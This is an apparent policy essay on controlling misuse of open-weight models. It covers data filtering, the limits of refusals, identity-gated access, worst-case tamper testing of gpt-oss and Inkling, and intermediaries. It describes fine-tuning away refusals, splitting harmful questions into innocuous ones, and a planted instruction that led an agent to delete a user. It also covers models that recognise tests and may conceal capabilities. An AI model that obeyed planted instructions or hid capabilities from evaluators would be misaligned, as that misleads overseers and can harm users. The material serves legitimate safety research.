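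Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data are easier to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Their developers usually publish the weights. Some, including the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have left viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss in accuracy was on a single family of viruses, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and in the most expensive case the computing cost $47 to $79.

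### Stronger filters and separable parts

Several studies have tried to improve on *Deep Ignorance*. They mostly use medicine or general biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. If a news article about a war contains two sentences on a disease, their method hides only those sentences. They estimated that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions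 more readily than an unfiltered one, so filtering out a subject need not prevent a developer from adding refusals.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. In simplified form, an ordinary training step is

w → w − ηg

where w stands for the weights, g for the direction in which error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER takes one step the other way on some of the medical documents that the filter removed:

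w → w + cηg

The multiplier c, which was 3 or 5 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the suppression. After DETER, a model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to regain ordinary performance on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after RMU. The DETER figure is about 20 times the figure for filtering alone, but still only around 0.01% of the pretraining text. When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08%, the model did no worse on medical questions than one with token filtering.

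*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to make a model's capabilities separable. The researchers added four small modules to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, but the shared weights change only about half the time, so much of the knowledge ends up in the module. Deleting the module leaves a model similar to one that was never trained on those papers. Since a developer can keep or delete each module separately, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Filtering the training data would take a separate run for each version.

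GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject, filtering let much of the unwanted material through. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method that removes biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. However, Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the removed knowledge.

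All these models are tiny by current standards. GRAM's largest had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. In the experiments on medical text, GRAM's subjects and proteins, filtering weakened the unwanted capability more in larger models, which gives some reason for optimism about scale. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt.

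It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more, but the two teams set their training budgets differently. Evidence from real releases is thin. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to explain such results.

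### Specific knowledge and general skill

Filtering works by removing documents, so it should work best when a capability depends on particular documents. Much of biology is like this. A model can't work out from general principles which mutations researchers observed in a certain virus, or which laboratory method succeeded after others had failed. Those facts come from experiments, and if the filter removes nearly every account of an experiment, the model has no other way to learn the result.

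Hacking seems to depend much less on particular documents. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code, work out what it does with unexpected input, and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. If a filter deleted every published description of an attack, the model could still learn to reason about code from millions of ordinary programs and bug reports. Deleting those as well would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

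Offensive and defensive cyber skills also overlap. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs writing malware with writing security tools, for example, and gathering intelligence on a target with monitoring threats to one's own systems. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely intertwined with useful ones.

In the GRAM experiments, deleting the cybersecurity module worked about as well as filtering, as measured by how well the model predicted the text of academic security papers. But the researchers left general code in the main training data, so a model that predicts those papers poorly might still be good at finding bugs. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when capabilities overlap substantially.

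O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude, and it may need some exposure to abusive text to recognise and avoid abuse. The researchers suspect that filtering training data can durably remove precise scientific knowledge but not a tendency to help with harmful requests.

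Filtering training data is a more promising safeguard for virology than for software security, but the difference has limits. Planning an experiment and working out why it failed take general reasoning, which a biology filter doesn't remove. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that a model may reconstruct harmful information from harmless sources. In software security, some attacks on unusual industrial equipment probably do depend on a few obscure manuals, which a filter could remove.

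Filtering has a drawback even when it works, because a model that knows little virology is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same methods can remove knowledge of historical events or unwelcome opinions. Weak tamper resistance partly eases this concern, because users who have the missing texts can retrain the model on them.

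### Control by choosing capabilities

The evidence complicates the persistence premise. Dangerous capabilities tend to persist because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, but users can remove refusals. A missing capability is a more durable safeguard than a refusal, although someone with the right data can still restore the capability if they make the effort.

Developers can control deliberate misuse through the model mainly by choosing which capabilities to create and whether to release the result. A developer that relies on filtering has to choose before pretraining, because changing its mind would require another training run. Separable modules would let it decide after training. It could study what each module adds, publish the weights without the virology module, and offer the full version to approved laboratories through its own service. Nobody has yet shown that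 this works at the scale of the leading models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Leaving dangerous skills out of a model would do less to prevent hacking. If hacking skill comes from general coding ability, a developer can't leave it out without giving up much of what makes the model worth publishing. The remaining option is then to test the model with its refusals removed and decide whether to release it.

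## Whether a model can tell harmful use from harmless use

If a developer could train refusals into a model so firmly that no fine-tuning would remove them, every copy would refuse the same requests, whoever ran it. That would be enough to control misuse only if the model refused the right requests, and for many kinds of misuse a harmful request can have exactly the same wording as a harmless one.

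### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that better training cannot solve this problem. In outline:

1. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who wants it and what they do with it.
2. The request need not contain those facts, and a person who means harm can leave them out.
3. A model can respond only to what it receives, so it has no basis for treating identical requests differently.
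4. It must therefore either refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to open an attachment, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is in the attachment or on a linked page, and the attacker doesn't have to show either to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also rule out uses such as marketing.

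Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a longer attack, in which the attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out targets, writes to them, and uses the stolen passwords to get into their accounts. The attacker's own software connects these steps, so the model may never receive the whole plan. The essay describes every step as harmless in itself. That is hard to accept for the last step, since few people have an innocent reason to log in with somebody else's stolen password, but much more plausible for the earlier ones, which recruiters and salespeople carry out every day.

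Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about biological weapons in 2024. They wrote that information on how to create pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were getting the raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help with some of this work, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure that a model could not help make a biological weapon, a developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

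Even a model that never wrote anything false could help someone mislead the public. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Homework poses a smaller version of the same problem, because a model asked to solve an equation cannot find out whether a teacher set it as a test. In the school app described earlier, the company could tell the model.

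People who favoured regulating models had already made this observation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while building the model.

### Refusing when the stakes are high enough

A model does not need to identify the malicious user to refuse sensibly. Let p be the chance that a request with a certain wording comes from someone who will do harm with the answer, H the harm that person would do, and B the benefit of the answer to an honest user. On average, refusing costs less than answering when

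pH > (1 − p)B

If one in 100,000 people asking a question is malicious, refusal is worthwhile once the harm from helping that person is about 100,000 times the benefit of helping an honest one. Help with a single phishing email falls far short of that ratio. Detailed help with making a virus more contagious might reach it, because the harm could run to many thousands of lives, and a developer could then reasonably refuse everyone, even though nearly all of them are honest. Requiring a model to be sure not to help a bioterrorist sets the bar too high, because a model that refused only the most dangerous questions would still make the bioterrorist's work harder.

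Harmful use is hard to tell from harmless use because an attacker chooses the wording and will look for wording that honest people often use. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how someone can split an obviously harmful question into ordinary technical ones. A person who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it could start by asking which features of viral proteins antibodies recognise, a question that immunology students also ask. Refusing to answer it would hurt many honest users and stop very few attackers. But the attacker must know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, so this method suits experts better than novices.

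Leaving knowledge out of the model, which was the aim of the filtering experiments, avoids the need to judge requests, but it withholds that knowledge from immunology students as well as terrorists.

### Exceptions and a correction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it. Their clearest example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. No fact about the user would make the request acceptable, so a model has all the information it needs to refuse, and they say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. They also mention memorised copyrighted text that a model might reproduce.

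Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured had consented. These images follow the same pattern as phishing, because a model can reliably refuse the abusive requests only by refusing all intimate imagery. Many developers do refuse all of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile. In the formula, B is small enough for a blanket refusal to make sense, whereas a model that refused to write emails would be close to useless.

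They add that a developer can try to enforce such a refusal in the model "at least for closed models". The qualification matters because people make child sexual abuse material with modified open-weight models. A model could in principle recognise every request for this material, but the safeguard fails if people can remove it by modifying the model.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument applies less strongly to other failures. If a model gives wrong answers to voters' questions about an election, researchers can discover this by testing the model, without knowing who will ask. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that studying models makes sense for such harms.

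### Agents and permissions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, extend the argument to agents, which can delete files or move money. They distinguish harmful content from harmful actions. An instruction to delete a user's account contains no offensive or dangerous text. Whether it does harm depends on whether the person in charge authorised the deletion. In their notation, an action a exceeds its permission when

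auth(a) ⊄ A

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses and A is the authority that the user granted. They argue that A is missing from the text the model reads, so training on text cannot teach a model to stay within it.

They cite an experiment with an agent that could delete accounts. A document it retrieved contained a planted instruction to delete a user as part of a supposed quality test. The original model refused. A version trained to resist planted instructions deleted the user, and such attacks succeeded against it 78% of the time, apparently because the request lacked the words it had learned to reject. In another study they cite, which involved no attacker, models kept to the minimum access a task needed throughout in fewer than 15% of requests.

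Li and Zhao conclude that safety for actions "cannot be installed in weights". Their own example counts against a claim that strong, because the original model refused the planted instruction, presumably based on the text. An operator can also write the agent's permissions into its instructions. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a model's guess about its permissions is a poor substitute for a separate program that checks every action against the actual list. They recommend using such a program. A clinic that runs a downloaded model can install one, but it does nothing to stop a user who wants the agent to break into other people's systems.

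They also treat disinformation as harmful content no matter who asks for it. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, since a false news story does no harm in a novel or in a detector's training data.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a post on the blog *Jural Networks*. O'Keefe thinks they make several important points but get some things wrong. He calls safety "sometimes a model property" because it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while at other times it is better to intervene on the surrounding system or the deployment context. Choosing where to intervene takes skill, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements that rule out either option unhelpful.

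The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether someone can judge a model safe without specifying where people will use it, while O'Keefe asks where to act. Someone may need the context to judge the danger and still find that changing the model is the most efficient way to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, and *AI as Normal Technology* credits it with reducing harmful and biased output and slowing down casual attackers. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds much of their critique compelling, but also reports the argument that changing a model in training can reduce misuse across many later applications.

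If the best place to intervene varies, as O'Keefe argues, a developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on the model even for misuse that the developer could have handled better another way.

### How a host supplies the missing facts

One response is to give the model more information about the user. But Wybitul points out that when a model infers someone's purpose from the request, it relies on a source the user controls, and anyone can claim to be a virologist. The user's emails and files would be harder to fake, but *AI as Normal Technology* warns that access to them would give the system far more personal data than most tasks need, which an attacker could then steal.

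Wybitul proposes that the host check credentials outside the conversation. Most requests would need no check. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or cybersecurity, the user would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The host would classify each answer by subject and release answers on restricted subjects only to users with the right credentials. Wybitul acknowledges drawbacks, including lost privacy, unequal access and delays when the classifier makes a mistake.

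OpenAI already does something similar for cybersecurity through a programme called Daybreak. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must show a government identity document and protect their accounts with a physical security key. Once OpenAI approves an account and the user switches Daybreak on, the model GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests than it does for other users. OpenAI forbids otherwise acceptable security work if the person has malicious intent or lacks permission to test the system, but the request may not reveal either fact.

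OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an idea of how much depends on who is allowed to use a model. The company tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. When OpenAI removed the filters around the model, as it does for approved defenders, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI controls misuse of this version by offering it only to users with a higher level of approval, not by making it better at recognising honest professionals. Publishing the weights would remove that restriction.

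Identity checks are fallible. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect them to prevent all misuse, and an employee with real credentials may still attack a system without permission. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the individual accounts affected and asked their owners to verify again. A host can make that correction later because it still controls the accounts.

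An account's history can show a host misuse that a single request would not. Two hundred emails about a deadline, addressed to staff at the same company and signed with different names, are strong evidence of phishing even if every message is harmless on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor consider detecting misuse this way a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests together and take time to decide. The analyst may also have outside evidence, such as a disinformation campaign on social media that used text the account had generated. An attacker can make the pattern harder to see by spreading requests over several accounts or providers.

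### What nobody can observe in a downloaded model

A downloaded model cannot check any of these facts. The person running it writes its instructions, which can falsely state that the user is a verified security researcher. If the model queries an outside service to confirm this, the same person controls the connection and can fake the reply. A digitally signed credential would be harder to forge, but its owner could lend it to others, and the model could not reliably learn whether the issuer had cancelled it. The model also has no record of earlier conversations unless the software around it keeps one. An attacker can delete that record, so the model cannot detect that it has already written 199 phishing emails for the same person.

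An honest operator, such as a hospital that knows which of its staff work in infectious diseases, can supply the missing context. Its absence is a problem mainly when the operator is the person the safeguard is supposed to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens the case for the model as a point of control, since even a permanent refusal would miss misuse that consists of ordinary requests. They infer that open and closed release might not differ much in safety, because the main defences have to be elsewhere in either case. But if a single request reveals little, observing use over time becomes more valuable, and they name monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models. A developer gives up that advantage when it releases the weights, because it can no longer see the other requests.

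It is uncertain how much open release gives up in practice. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence on how well providers' monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little, and they wanted the comparison made separately for each type of misuse. For child sexual abuse material, a single request is enough to justify a refusal, and the main loss from open release is that users can train the refusal away. For phishing, the loss is the account history, which could show a pattern of misuse. If attackers run the model on their own computers, the first outsiders who could notice the pattern are the companies that deliver the emails and the people who receive them.

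## Testing the worst that released weights allow

A host can test its model as customers will use it, with the filters on and abusive accounts banned. If the model answers a dangerous question but a filter blocks the answer, the host can fairly count the test as a pass. That result means little for published weights, which people can run without the filter, so a developer that intends to publish has to find out what a capable person could get from the model after altering it.

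*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used both standards in 2025. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent as a hosted service with safeguards and treated it as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune that model to reach the same level.

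### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how far apart the two standards can be. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards intact and the same model's dangerous capability once somebody has removed them. Measuring this directly would take a set of real weapons questions with expert answers. They knew of no such set, and publishing one could be dangerous in itself, so they used an estimate:

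E = a × c

Here a is the share of WMDP questions that a model answers correctly, c is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with, and E is its effective dangerous capability. WMDP is the multiple-choice test from the filtering experiments.

They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning on a small number of examples or by editing the weights directly. In biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the refusals had blocked access to the models' knowledge without reducing it.

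With accuracy unchanged, the gap is

a × (c after removal − c before removal)

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both models, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. Tests of the original models would not have shown this growth, because E stayed below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion weights. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish could have thought its largest model was about as safe as its smallest. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

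These numbers are rough. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so much of the smallest model's 55% may not reflect knowledge, and the true growth could be steeper. But multiplying the two scores assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, which could exaggerate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, both with fairly weak safeguards. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while editing the weights directly barely lowered it.

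For a release decision, E after the safeguards are removed is more useful than the gap. A model that never refuses has no gap, however dangerous it is, and stronger refusals widen the gap without making altered copies any more dangerous. Filtering the training data could lower that value of E, but better refusals would not.

### Simulating a capable attacker

In a worst-case evaluation, testers remove the model's refusals, train it in the dangerous subject, and give it tools that an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line. They may let it attempt each task many times. They then compare its scores with those of human experts, to judge how dangerous the ability is in itself, and with those of models that people can already use, to judge how much danger the release would add.

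The result depends heavily on which attacker the testers assume. A developer can't infer what a government laboratory could do in a year from a test of what a student could do in a weekend. Zhang argues that developers are often vague about the attacker, and proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

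### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss appears to be the first worst-case evaluation that a developer reported doing before publishing a model's weights. Earlier developers had mostly measured how often the released version refused. In the study, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

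They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. It still did well on ordinary science questions. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions, with a command line. For comparison they used o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both subjects.

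On a long-answer test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The altered version beat the experts, who scored roughly 20%. But on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it fell short of the 54% that a strong expert gets, even though the team had built training data for this skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three biology tests.

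The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though often by a small margin. In four more tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, at least one other open-weight model scored close to it on most of the original tests.

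The extra training barely improved its hacking. Its score on professional-level competition problems rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the team gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

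Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison with other open-weight models was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the team did not give those models the same harmful training. But the team may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

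METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3 but not how close it came to those thresholds.

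The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could download its more capable version.

### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar decision about Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models the company released in July 2026. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and their responses to a wide range of other harmful requests. One set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

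Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI studied how the model responded to vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and where they tested safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than its rivals'.

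The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models were still comparable to other open-weight models. This seems to have been a milder attack than OpenAI's, which also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes its results without giving scores, so readers can't tell how large a difference it would have considered meaningful.

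Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before the company widened access, and that Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### How many developers test this way

Tests like these are still unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They compared each developer's testing with four criteria for "proportional evaluation", or testing that accounts for the distinct risks of open weights. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

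Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in 2025. Meta said it had assessed Llama for weapons risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported how often Qwen2.5 complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects, apparently testing it with its safeguards intact. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. Developers may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders cannot rely on them.

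Full worst-case testing takes expertise, computing power and dangerous data, so demanding it for every small model on Hugging Face would be wasteful. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and simpler tests for one that is well behind. A developer must still do some testing to learn which level applies.

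The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. As *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains, the code lets the results of lighter evaluations determine whether a developer needs more extensive ones. It also calls for evaluations to match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. That is awkward for open-weight models, because a developer should expect some people to alter the model and ignore its terms of use.

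### A threshold that moves with society's defences

A developer also has to decide what result would be bad enough to stop a release. Tse and colleagues base that decision on four dimensions, and publishing the weights affects each of them.

| Dimension | What it covers | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Field of use, users, regulation and oversight | People run copies in more settings, often without oversight |
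| Threat source | Malicious users, human error, and faults in the model or the systems around it | More people can alter the model, sometimes with unexpected results |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards, especially abilities that an attacker otherwise lacks | Evaluators have to consider what a well-resourced group could extract |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can adapt the model for their own use |

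The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from altered copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues apply their stricter standard for open weights by setting lower capability thresholds than for hosted models. An evaluator who uses these thresholds has to avoid counting the same danger twice. The thresholds are lower partly because people can make a published model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. If the evaluator has already fine-tuned the model for the test, its score includes much of that danger. The larger number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring would still justify a somewhat lower threshold.

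The threshold can also rise. Suppose a model could help a biology graduate fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. If companies that make DNA don't check their orders, the graduate may be able to buy what the experiment needs, and the model could belong in the red zone. If all of them start checking, the model might move to yellow, even though its weights and test scores haven't changed. Better cyber defences could have the same effect on a model that is good at hacking, and Tse and colleagues point out that defenders might use open-weight models to build them. The threshold would fall again if models improved faster than the defences.

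A developer therefore has to test the weights without relying on any particular setting, but to decide whether the result is acceptable, it has to consider the world in which people will use the weights.

That judgement is hard to make well. The framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two evaluators with identical test results could choose different zones. The weights will also reach every country, including those with the weakest defences. And a company that wants to publish has an incentive to be optimistic about society's resilience. Thinking Machines makes the readiness of outside defences one of its two main conditions for a safe release, but acknowledges that it has not settled how to measure that readiness.

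### The limits of a test score

Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what people could extract from a model. That seems too strong. A test shows what one team achieved with its own methods and budget, so its score is a lower bound, and an attacker with better methods could exceed it.

A simple rule in a test can hide a lot of a model's ability. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) repeated a cybersecurity benchmark with 26 models, 19 of them open-weight. Under the original rules, a model that ran out of turns scored zero for the whole task, even if it had completed parts of it. When the models had enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models scored level with or above the two strongest closed models in the study, and one of the open-weight models did so at less than a tenth of the cost.

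A model might also do badly because it recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies models' internal ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and warns that models that can tell the difference may conceal dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning that rewards success should make concealment harder, but it may not draw out everything the model can do.

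Extensive testing sometimes fails to settle whether a model could enable serious harm. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 statement that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can strengthen that model's safeguards later because it hosts the model, but a developer with equally uncertain results could not do this for weights it had already released.

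Results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever they change a model's training, design, tools or method of release, but once the weights are released, other people make many of the changes. Casper and colleagues note that evaluating thousands of derivatives is already difficult, and that tampering tests are especially hard to run on that scale because of the computing needed for fine-tuning.

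The models used for comparison also improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A new model that matches its open-weight rivals is therefore much more capable than one that matched them when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as the added risk compared with existing models.

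Supporters of openness reply that publication itself leads to better testing. An open letter on Microsoft's site (2026) argues that open weights let a broad community of researchers find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. This is an advantage over a model that only its developer can inspect. But if outsiders discover a dangerous ability after publication, it is too late to stop the release, so the discovery mainly helps defenders and the makers of later models. Giving outside testers the weights before the release decision would provide part of the benefit while their findings could still affect that decision.

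A test score sets a minimum on what attackers could get from a model, but not on the harm they will do. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and its simulated networks were simpler than real companies' networks, so a high score on such tests could be followed by a disaster or by no harm at all.

Studies of what people do with a model come closer to measuring harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged the plans. In response, the developer trained the model against the kinds of help the study identified and updated its content moderation system. Neither measure would have been reliable for published weights. The study measured only plans, however,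 and anyone who wrote a convincing one would still have had to get the materials, do the work and avoid being caught.

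## Control by hosting sites, cloud providers and other intermediaries

A person who wants to run a published model has to find the files, convert them into a form their software can load, and get a machine with enough memory. Many people instead pay for an app or website that runs the model for them. Companies handle most of these steps and can refuse service. Where companies reliably refuse, the premise that nobody can take over the control a developer gives up is false.

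### From the repository to the user

| Step | Who can act | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A hosting site can remove files, label them or ban an uploader | Find a copy under another account or on another site |
| Conversion and running software | Maintainers can decline to support a model; a registry can stop listing it | Keep an old version, change the code or load the file directly |
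| Rented hardware | A cloud provider can check identities, watch how much computing a customer uses and close accounts | Rent from another provider or buy hardware |
| Owned hardware | A chip seller can refuse a sale | Buy second-hand or use an ordinary computer |
| App or website | The operator can filter requests, keep logs and ban users; an app store can remove the app | Use another service or run the model at home |
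| Payment | A card processor can refuse the operator's business | Pay another way or use a free tool |

Some of these companies can see much more of how a model is used than others. A managed host runs the model itself, so it has much the same controls as a developer of closed models. A cloud company that only rents out machines knows who its customer is and how much computing they use, but not necessarily what the model writes. A repository can see that a model was downloaded, but not what happens to it afterwards.

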